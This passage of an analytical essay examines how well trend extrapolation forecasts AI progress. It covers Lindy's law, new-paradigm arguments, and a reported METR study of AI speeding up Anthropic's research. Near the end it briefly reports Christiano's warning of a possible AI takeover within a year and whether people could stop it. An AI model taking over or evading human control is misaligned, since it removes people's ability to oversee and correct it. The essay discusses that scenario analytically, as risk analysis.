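Three failed predictions, chosen because they failed, can't show how often such predictions fail. Alexander himself mentions a trend that did stop, in the airspeed record. AI Impacts found that the record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, then by 129 a year until 1976. Another decade at that pace would have added about 1,300 miles per hour, but the record has stayed at around 2,200 because no government wanted to pay for anything faster. Extrapolations of solar power have also missed. Farmer and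 Lafond noted that simply extending its growth would have it supplying 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027, but it still supplies only a few percent.

Their cost data are better evidence for Alexander's position than his own examples. Across thousands of forecasts, progress showed no clear tendency to fall behind the trend for about the first decade. If trends often bent soon after a forecast, progress would have tended to fall behind much earlier.

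### Expecting a trend to last as long as it has

Alexander recommends that people who don't understand what drives a trend default to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22 percent chance of fewer than two.

The 22 percent matches a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. If something has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least Y × t more is

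1 / (1 + Y)

Gott reasoned that an observer is equally likely to encounter something at any point in its lifetime, so half the time more of that lifetime lies ahead than behind. By the same reasoning, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/9, or 78 percent, chance of lasting at least two more.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that this reasoning holds only while the observer doesn't know the thing's age. Once she does, the answer depends on how long things of that sort usually last:

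chance of lasting Y × t more = S((1 + Y) × t) / S(t)

S(t) is the share of such things that last at least t years. Gott's rule gives a 90-year-old man an even chance of reaching 180, but human lifespans show that this is wrong.

Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year gave them 26 percent. They won in 2005. One result proves little, but the second calculation, unlike the first, used a fact about how the competition works.

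Caves concludes that people should use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. Alexander reserves it for "true ignorance", so they disagree less than they first seem to. AI progress does have time scales, such as how long companies take to build data centres and how long investors will wait for profits, and someone who knows these should use them instead of the rule.

A figure like 22 percent also depends on whether the rule describes the median or the average remaining time. In Gott's version, a seven-year-old trend has a median of seven years remaining, and the average is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns signals from alien civilizations, derives the distribution of lifetimes for a version in which the average remaining time equals the present age. In that version, the chance of surviving is inversely proportional to the square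 of the total duration, so the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40 percent.

The starting date matters just as much. By Gott's rule, the growth of training compute since 2010 has an 11 percent chance of ending within two years, while the faster progress since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 has a nearly 50 percent chance.

### Razor blades

Some critics think that extending a trend without knowing its cause provides no evidence. They cite a joke chart from The Economist that extended the trend in blades per razor to predict when the first 14-bladed model would go on sale. Similarly, few people would buy a company's shares only because the price had risen for three years.

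The cost studies are a good reply to the strong form of this objection. Farmer and Lafond's model includes nothing about how polystyrene or transistors are made, yet its forecast errors were about as large as it predicted. A steady trend was therefore some evidence about the future even for someone who knew nothing about its causes.

The razor chart is funny because readers know that a fifth blade hardly improves a shave and that a face has limited room. Knowledge like that should override a base rate. Shares are different because investors trade on past prices, so if a rise reliably predicted another rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. A base rate for share prices is no use for forecasting the cost of polystyrene, or vice versa. The critics are right that a forecaster needs a reason to choose one reference class over another, and a chart of past values doesn't supply one.

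### What carries over to AI

A forecaster who extrapolates AI's own trends to avoid analogies still relies on one when using other technologies, such as polystyrene, to judge whether those trends will persist. Nagy and colleagues explicitly treat all technologies as draws from one collection, in which the same process operates everywhere and only the parameters differ. Farmer and Lafond call their version of this assumption bold. They tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, about three quarters of which were chemicals or metals, so a forecaster still has to judge whether AI time horizons are similar enough to belong in the collection. Some of the smoothest trends in it may also be smooth partly because companies aimed for them, as chip makers did with Moore's law.

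A longer record makes comparison with other technologies matter less for some purposes. The solar forecast used solar's own 33 years of data for the drift and the size of the shocks, and used other technologies only for the form of the model and the carry-over. The forecast for METR's line had to borrow the size of the shocks as well, but as AI's record grows, a forecaster can estimate that size from AI data alone. If K stayed the same, though, having 33 yearly changes instead of seven would cut the typical two-year error by only about a quarter, because most of that error comes from future shocks.

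AI's own record is much less useful for estimating how often the rate will change. METR's time horizons have had one clear change of rate in seven years. A trend that changes rate every 20 years on average would show exactly one change in seven years about a quarter of the time, and so would one that changes every three years. But the chance of another change within two years is about 10 percent for the first trend and 49 percent for the second. Forecasters therefore still need data from other technologies, though these are a poor match because some of AI Impacts' trends cover centuries with almost no progress.

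The formula is also harder to apply to capabilities than to costs. A halving of cost means the same thing whether a product starts at ten dollars or ten cents. The time horizon has a true zero, so its doublings are at least well defined. Because the zero of Epoch's index is arbitrary, a forecaster would have to apply the formula to the raw score and assume that a point gained this year is worth as much as one gained in 2023.

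Costs also seem to change more smoothly than capabilities. Before 1945, the best explosives were about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts counts that as roughly 7,000 years of progress in one step, yet it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Base rates from cost data therefore probably understate how abruptly capabilities can change. They are most relevant to how fast a fixed level of AI performance will get cheaper, and much less relevant to when AI systems will first reach a new level.

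## Whether an expected new kind of AI makes present trends irrelevant

Some researchers think AI's own trend lines, like base rates from other technologies, are a poor guide to when AI will reach a new level, because they expect the most capable AI to come from a method nobody has found yet. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

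1. AGI will come from a new paradigm.
2. Present trends measure the present paradigm.
3. Therefore present trends show nothing about when AGI will arrive.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing about the present paradigm affects how soon someone finds the next one. Most replies dispute this assumption.

People use the argument for opposite purposes. Yann LeCun, who now runs the start-up AMI Labs, uses it to dismiss fears that AI will escape human control. Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, use it to warn that AGI could arrive with very little notice.

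### From a line to an ability

If Anyone Builds It concedes that a trend which has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two. But a forecaster also has to convert the projected value into something people care about, and for perplexity nobody knows the conversion in advance. By Hoffmann's formula, for example, perplexity fell from about 7.3 for Gopher to 7.0 for Chinchilla. A forecaster who had predicted that fall exactly still would not have known which exams Chinchilla would pass.

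Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes the same point with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

This objection doesn't depend on a new paradigm, and a better measure weakens it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI requires a time horizon somewhere between one working month (167 hours) and ten working years (20,000 hours). The top of that range is 120 times the bottom, but only about seven doublings away, which would take two years at the 3.6-month pace or four years at the seven-month pace. The uncertainty is much greater if AGI needs abilities that METR's tasks don't test, since a system could then reach any horizon and still lack them.

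### Ideas that change what compute can do

Yudkowsky wrote his post as an imaginary dialogue with forecasters who took their targets from biology. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected human-level AI to follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so Moravec had extended the hardware trend almost perfectly, but human-level AI did not follow.

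Yudkowsky explains the failure by arguing that the date of AGI depends on three factors: how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first has been graphed. Available compute is rising and the compute required falls as knowledge grows, so at some point there will be enough to build AGI. He can therefore predict that AGI will come, but not when. Unless it comes very soon, he expects developers to reach it by a route that today's forecasters don't know.

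His best example of how much the method matters is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings. The 2007 winning entry averaged the predictions of 107 different models. Today a team with that much compute would train one larger network, but in 2007 larger networks hardly did better, and nobody had a standard way to turn more compute into better results. Someone who extended a chart of training compute that year would have learned little about what AI systems would do next.

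The first comment on the post makes a good reply, which is that compute has grown by many powers of ten over the history of AI and human research effort by only a few, so compute probably explains more of the progress. Yudkowsky and the commenter could both be right, since compute may have mattered so much only because researchers found methods that could use it. Cotra's report, the main target of the dialogue, also relied on a trend in compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the report's assumptions held up, though its forecast date no longer looks plausible.

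In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a more radical break. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple general-purpose learning algorithm that researchers haven't yet worked out. His evidence is that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, and that this one design, without modification, let people invent farming, science and rockets. He points out that Kaplan's team found different scaling curves even for two types of language model, so he considers today's curves irrelevant to a learner that works on a different principle.

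Byrnes guesses that training such a system would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or under about 2 × 10²² operations. At growth of four to five times a year, the largest training runs passed that level around 2017 or 2018. If he is right, compute hasn't been the obstacle for years, and extending its trend can't help predict when the missing idea will come. He says "probably 5 to 25 years" and stresses that nobody knows. His compute estimate rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, which many neuroscientists and AI researchers would dispute.

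Byrnes also expects the new method to go from obscurity to superhuman ability after at most 30 person-years of work. One reply to his post argues that a weaker version would come first. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters, so its gains would become part of the existing trends, perhaps bending them. The commenter notes that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and estimates that going from a skilled human level to well beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. At the usual growth in compute, that would take two to four years. But a company whose data centres were already large enough could cover the gap immediately, and Byrnes's system would start on a single graphics card. The commenter's timing is therefore convincing only if the first version needs a large cluster, which Byrnes disputes.

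### Abilities that language models may lack

LeCun's version of the argument has grown stronger. In May 2025, he said that developers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That left open whether LLMs with other improvements could get there. By September 2026, he was telling students in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence at all, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

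His reasons concern the physical world. In a speech in Seoul in October, reported by the Chinese site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where the next step in a sequence is fairly predictable, but argued that most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict. Teenagers learn to drive in a few hours, he said, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a task without training for it. He wants developers to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions.

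He also compares quantities of data. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his estimate that a typical large model learns from about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in some two megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of a little over 100 terabytes. These totals are surprisingly close, and they fit the view that developers have enough data but lack a good enough learning procedure as well as they fit the view that text is the wrong material.

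If LeCun is right, METR's trend could continue for years without bringing AGI closer, because METR measures mostly the kind of work at which he expects language models to do well. He therefore rejects the assumption Kwa and colleagues relied on, that different abilities will keep improving together. He expects progress in software to outpace progress in the physical world.

### How new a new paradigm has to be

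Yudkowsky thinks even a modest change could invalidate Cotra's calculations, such as a better way of training a network in specialised parts, which he would count as ordinary deep learning. Changes of that size are almost certain to come, but they have also come before, and the trend lines of the last few years already include their effects, as they include those of reasoning models.

Byrnes and LeCun define a new paradigm much more strictly. Byrnes says language models won't reach superhuman intelligence even with images, reinforcement learning and better tools. METR's chart includes no system as different as the one he expects, so the present trends do leave out a new paradigm in this stricter sense. But the claim that AGI requires such a system is highly contested, and Byrnes says he isn't arguing for it in his post. The trends remain relevant if the definition is loose enough to make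 a new paradigm nearly certain.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander proposes a way to place a new paradigm between these extremes. He treats AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in about 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. He asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and language models will be. Since the brain is a network of neurons, he thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and will probably use deep learning. Alexander says even LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning, in which case the two would disagree only about the last nine years of the tree.

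### What a successor would inherit

In his main reply, Alexander grants that AGI needs a new paradigm but denies that this puts it far away. Using Lindy's law, he reasons that because the transformer appeared nine years ago, an equally important advance has a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, he gives a 25 percent chance within five. These figures match Gott's rule, which gives a one-in-four chance that a wait ends within a third of the time already elapsed. The same rule gives a one-in-four chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and it has the weaknesses that Caves identified. The argument is a reasonable answer to someone who assumes that a new paradigm won't arrive in our lifetimes, but it hardly works as a forecast.

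He also argues that a successor to the present paradigm would start with its resources. Scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and companies have now built the data centres. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try ideas that researchers have already proposed, and then progress from where it stopped, at the same rate. Earlier changes of method give some support to his claim that progress would resume where it stopped, because most trends continued without a large jump. But the rate usually changed, so they give little support to his claim that it would stay the same.

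Some evidence suggests that investors would fund a new idea. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026), even though LeCun told his audience there that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also said at Davos in January that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Google DeepMind therefore has a reason to look for alternatives while it continues to build language models.

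LeCun is less confident that the leading companies would switch. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he described Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging", with companies afraid to leave language models in case they fall behind. Alexander agrees that they won't take the risk while scaling still works. He and LeCun disagree about how quickly the companies could change approach once it stops working, and Alexander's estimate of a few months is plausible only if someone has already had the right idea. Byrnes compares the search for such an idea to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. More money might or might not have produced a proof by now.

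Today's AI systems might also help find the new paradigm, in which case faster progress now would bring it closer. Byrnes expects them to remain useful tools, like the software libraries researchers already use. LeCun's concession about programming and mathematics casts some doubt on that expectation, since much of AI research consists of both. The next section covers measurements of how much AI systems speed up research.

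### Starting from the task

Erdil agrees with the critics that people who extrapolate from AI's present abilities will miss new ones, but he doesn't conclude that forecasters have nothing to go on. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed the important things AI could do. The table omits answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, all now among AI's main uses. A robotics benchmark would also mislead, because today's systems would score so badly that a straight line through their results might not reach the top for decades, and benchmark scores rarely rise in straight lines.

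Erdil criticises a forecast by Daron Acemoglu for the same reason. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He took the 20 percent of American work, weighted by wages, that language models might affect, and assumed that companies would find 23 percent of it worth automating. That leaves 4.6 percent of all work, on which he expected costs to fall by about 15 percent. Erdil considers the result reasonable if AI in ten years is only better language models, but he doesn't think it will be.

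His alternative starts from what a task requires. He thinks developers now have enough data for most tasks but still lack a learning procedure as good as the brain's, so he asks which tasks the brain's procedures handle best. Because evolution had a very long time to refine seeing and moving and very little to refine scientific reasoning, he expects AI to match people at science sooner than at physical work. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

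This gives a different reading of LeCun's teenage driver. The teenager learns quickly because she inherited an excellent procedure for seeing and moving, so a machine that drives badly may be facing one of the hardest tasks for machines. Its bad driving therefore doesn't show that its method has reached a dead end, though this doesn't mean that language models will eventually learn to drive.

Erdil's position is also a compromise in another way. He discards the trend in what AI systems can do, but his estimate for 2030 still depends on how fast developers' total compute grows. Most people who expect a new paradigm could also rely on the compute trend, since developers can use chips to test new ideas as well as to train language models. Byrnes is an exception, because he thinks researchers could find the new method with very little compute.

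### Two hypotheses in one forecast

A forecaster who can't decide whether present methods suffice doesn't have to choose. Let c be the probability that they do, p the chance of AGI by some date if they do, and q the chance by the same date if a new method is needed. Then the overall chance is

P = c × p + (1 − c) × q

Suppose the forecaster considers both possibilities equally likely, with p at 70 percent and q at 20 percent. The overall chance is half of 70 plus half of 20, or 45 percent.

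New trend data can change this forecast. If the forecaster raises p from 70 to 80 percent after METR's next measurements, her total rises from 45 to 50 percent. The total rises half as much as p because she gives present methods 50 percent credence. For someone who gives them 10 percent, the total would rise from 25 to 26 percent.

The data can also change c, but only if the two hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose the forecaster thinks METR's trend has a 90 percent chance of holding for another year if present methods suffice, and a 45 percent chance if they don't. With p and q unchanged, Bayes' theorem gives these results.

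| What happens in the next year | Probability that present methods suffice | Chance of AGI by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing measured yet | 50% | 45% |
| The trend holds | 67% | 53% |
| The trend stalls | 15% | 28% |
| The trend holds, but both hypotheses made this equally likely | 50% | 45% |

The stall moves the forecast twice as far as continued progress does, because continued progress was likely anyway. Someone who shares LeCun's view of what METR measures, as in the last row, expects language models to keep improving at software whether or not they lead to AGI, so an improvement is no evidence to them about which hypothesis is true.

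Finally, trends can change q. If better AI systems made it easier to find a new method, and q rose from 20 to 30 percent as a result, the total would again reach 50 percent. The claim that trends are irrelevant depends on assuming that this cannot happen.

Present trends are therefore completely irrelevant only to someone who is certain that AGI needs a new method and that present progress doesn't affect the search for it. Byrnes says he could be wrong about language models, so the trends should count for something even on his view. Someone who is certain of both would still need a value for q. The need for a new method doesn't make q small, and Yudkowsky, who thinks we can't date AGI from trend lines, expects it well before 2050.

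### What someone who expects a new kind of AI should predict

The claim that future AI will be different can protect almost any opinion from evidence. People who fear AI can dismiss reassuring results, and people who doubt AI can dismiss impressive ones, because those results concern today's systems. People who predict AGI can answer a historical comparison by saying that nothing like AGI has existed before, and an obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. If they haven't specified the system, nobody can test it, and they can always claim another difference.

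The claim could still be true. Someone who predicted in 1940 that nuclear weapons would be different from earlier explosives would have been right. But physicists at the time could point to experiments on fission, and a person who expects a new kind of AI needs something comparable, such as a stated limit on present methods that later systems could exceed.

Yudkowsky accepts a version of this demand, saying that anyone whose model is good enough to produce a date for AGI should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. He declines to name a year, and advises people to assume they will get at most two years' warning. In the dialogue, his opponents object that his reasoning would have led him in 1988 to expect AGI before 2010, since he thinks engineers predictably need less compute than biological estimates imply. He admits the objection has some weight.

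He did make one checkable guess. He thought that if developers scaled up the exact GPT design of 2021 with the training techniques of the time, its loss would probably level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the ability people might expect of a GPT-4. Systems built around language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, so his guess about the unaided design may still be right. It would still have misled anyone who used it to forecast the field, because the trend continued with those additions.

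Byrnes gives a clearer test. He says language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, so a single success would refute him. His claims about the successor are much harder to check in advance. He expects it to look like an unimportant research topic until shortly before it becomes superhuman, so he predicts no warning signs, which is also what people would see if no such method were coming.

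LeCun's examples of cars and robots could serve as tests if he gave dates for them and said which systems count as language models. Many systems now combine a language model with images, video and trial-and-error learning. If one of them learned to drive anywhere after a few hours' practice, LeCun could call it a world model while his critics called it a language model with more data.

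## What happens to the trends when AI speeds up AI research

The trend on METR's chart could change even if nobody finds a new kind of AI. It depends on spending, chips, data and research labour, and until recently people supplied almost all of the labour. AI agents now do some of it and can do more as they improve, so the capability that forecasters plot now affects its own growth. Measurements from years when AI did little of the research are therefore weak evidence about years when it does more, even if the systems of 2028 closely resemble today's.

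Economists had a similar problem with inflation. In the 1960s unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by tolerating higher inflation. When inflation rose, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation fitted under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. AI progress doesn't depend on expectations in the same way, so only part of this "Lucas critique" carries over. The useful part is his remedy of modelling the process behind a curve before extending the curve into new conditions.

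### A simple feedback model

Let A be the capability of the best AI systems as a multiple of today's, on a scale where steady progress means steady doubling, as with the time horizon. A simple model is

growth rate of A = g × A^(f − d)

Here g is today's growth rate, f is how strongly better AI speeds up research, and d is how quickly each advance makes the next one harder to find, beyond what extra staff and chips can offset.

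If f equals d, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. If f is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. If f is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in the equation on a particular date, so the model must fail before then. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Time each doubling takes | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
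|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent longer than the last | 7-fold | 31-fold | 107-fold |
| The same as the last | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 10 percent less than the last | 10-fold | About 400-fold | About 4 million-fold |

After a year, the three cases are closer together than the two ends of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours), so a forecaster watching the chart could easily miss the difference until the second year.

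The model treats research as one activity, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks it into parts, with capability depending on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each supplied half of past growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier steps, she estimates that doubling total progress takes four to nine times the labour.

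Finding ideas faster also uses them up sooner, so a fixed amount of help from AI would speed up research only temporarily. The help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate for today to about ten times, as if every researcher at the company had ten days for each day that passes outside.

Her answer depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and experiments. Tripling progress would take 27 times the labour if labour's exponent were one third instead of one half, and about five times if it were two thirds. She also assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work took half of researchers' time before coding sped up, even instant coding could at most double their output. Kwa presents this view as his own and notes that colleagues disagree.

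### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to find out whether this feedback has begun. For 11 weeks, METR's staff studied internal test scores, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on agents and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic in a small number of cases withheld information it considered too sensitive.

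The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This fits METR's overall judgment that progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Extrapolations differ enormously across that range. Suppose time horizons used to double every four months and now keep pace with the index. Over two years, they would grow about 220-fold at 1.3 times the old rate and about 260,000-fold at three times the old rate.

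Three of the models behind the estimate are not public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives an earlier estimate of 1.7, made without the newest models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR handles the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

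METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it as of October 2026. If Anthropic is now moving at 1.9 times its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times that speed without AI's help. METR thinks other causes mattered much more in late 2025, when the speed-up began, which is plausible because the agents were weaker then. If so, the single bend in October 2025 probably combines two episodes with different mixes of causes.

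Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the public case for the 80 percent. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since Claude learned to write code unaided for hours at about the time the scores began to rise faster. Researchers told METR that they could now try many more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

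Cotra is surprised by how well the polls match her tenfold estimate, but METR treats them as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and finishing their own tasks faster doesn't necessarily speed up the company. Cotra's estimate could also easily have been fivefold or 27-fold, so the match adds little evidence.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which depended on the removed material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

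Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said the details were commercially sensitive, a reason separate from the company's stated worry about speeding up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80 percent figure, which matters more to a forecast than any other number in the report.

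There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. The finding also contradicted what METR's staff expected. Research normally gets harder and depends on compute, so they thought a large acceleration would require remarkable growth in some other input. Most of the project's staff now accept the twofold figure, but they still disagree among themselves, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

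METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. This is the public finding most relevant to whether f will stay above d, but it is also among the least certain.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration below a factor of two. Rodriguez says METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Nobody can reliably tell 1.97 from 2 when the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so a threshold at exactly two will always be hard to apply.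 Anthropic has since said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

### Other explanations

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rodriguez cites, points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If the analysis allows for the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. Both can be right, but Ord's point still weakens the public evidence, and readers have to take the rest on trust.

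Naam says that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can copy proven methods, which is faster than inventing them, but it loses this advantage once it catches up. The drop to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models fits his view. METR adds that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did, and that its progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the catching-up explanation on public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli came away convinced by METR.

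Naam also reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding on training compute is compatible with theirs, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

The two accounts also overlap. If Anthropic buys ten times as much work from its agents, an economist can record a rise in spending while METR records AI doing research, and both would be right. A forecaster cares about whether the input can keep growing, which depends on the company's budget and on how good the agents are.

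*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes another possible feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of that acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows any faster. Two companies that start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year would together grow 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

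### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed several prominent forecasts within days. thezvi quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who moved his median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system able to take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. The project's forecasters now all expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They name METR's report as the biggest influence. They estimate that the acceleration is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

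They combined a trend with a mechanism, and the forecast depends on both. Lifland's older median of mid-2030 is about 3.6 years after November 2026. If progress ran 1.9 times as fast from now on, 3.6 years of progress would take 1.9 years and end in autumn 2028. His older forecast probably allowed for some speed-up already, so even that date is probably too early. To reach 2027, he has to expect the speed-up to keep growing, or think that today's systems are closer to the goal than he did before. Much of the project's discussion concerns one part of the mechanism, "research taste", which is the ability to choose promising ideas. People still supply it, and the index doesn't measure it directly.

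Cotra also uses both. Her tenfold figure comes from a causal model, while her warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year comes from what she calls a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds. Benjamin Todd's forecast in thezvi's first post is closer to pure trend extrapolation. He extends Anthropic's data on the share of its research that Claude leads, which rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with perhaps near-full automation by the end of that year. Forecasters have more reason than usual to expect this curve to bend, because a share can't exceed 100 percent and the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first.

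Paul Christiano gave three days of lectures in November and then an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. thezvi reports that he expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. In the dispute over AlphaGo, Christiano expected mostly continuous progress. He hasn't necessarily changed his mind, since an accelerating curve can be continuous. But a capability trend alone can't predict the date of a takeover, because that also depends on what the systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.

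The updates look large partly because earlier forecasts were low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and he now says he was seriously wrong. thezvi considers a superhuman researcher in 2027 less likely than not and suspects that some people are overreacting to a few points on one company's graph. His concern about the graph is reasonable. The forecasters could answer that those points matter because of the mechanism, but Anthropic's redactions make the mechanism's key parameters the hardest to check.

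### Lasting and temporary changes of rate

By late 2027 the competing explanations should have produced different results.

| Explanation | Anthropic's pace by late 2027 | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump from a larger training run | Back to the old rate, starting from a higher level | Little speed-up between models trained with similar compute |
| Catching up | Close to the pace of the other leading companies | No similar speed-up at companies that were already ahead |
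| Faster growth in spending | Fast only while spending keeps accelerating | Budgets, staff numbers and compute for experiments |
| A fixed amount of help from AI | A gradual return towards the old rate | Researchers' gains from AI level off |
| Growing help from AI | Still about twice the old rate, or faster | Researchers' gains keep rising, and other companies speed up too |

The index alone may not separate the last two rows for some time, because ideas could take a year or more to become noticeably harder to find. Repeated experiments that randomly assign researchers to work with or without AI would show much sooner whether the gains are still growing, and would be far better evidence than polls on Slack. Scores on work that is harder to check would also help. Naam's internal task horizons have grown slowly at the 80 percent level, which is a reason to doubt that the index captures everything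 research requires, though METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated real-world progress.

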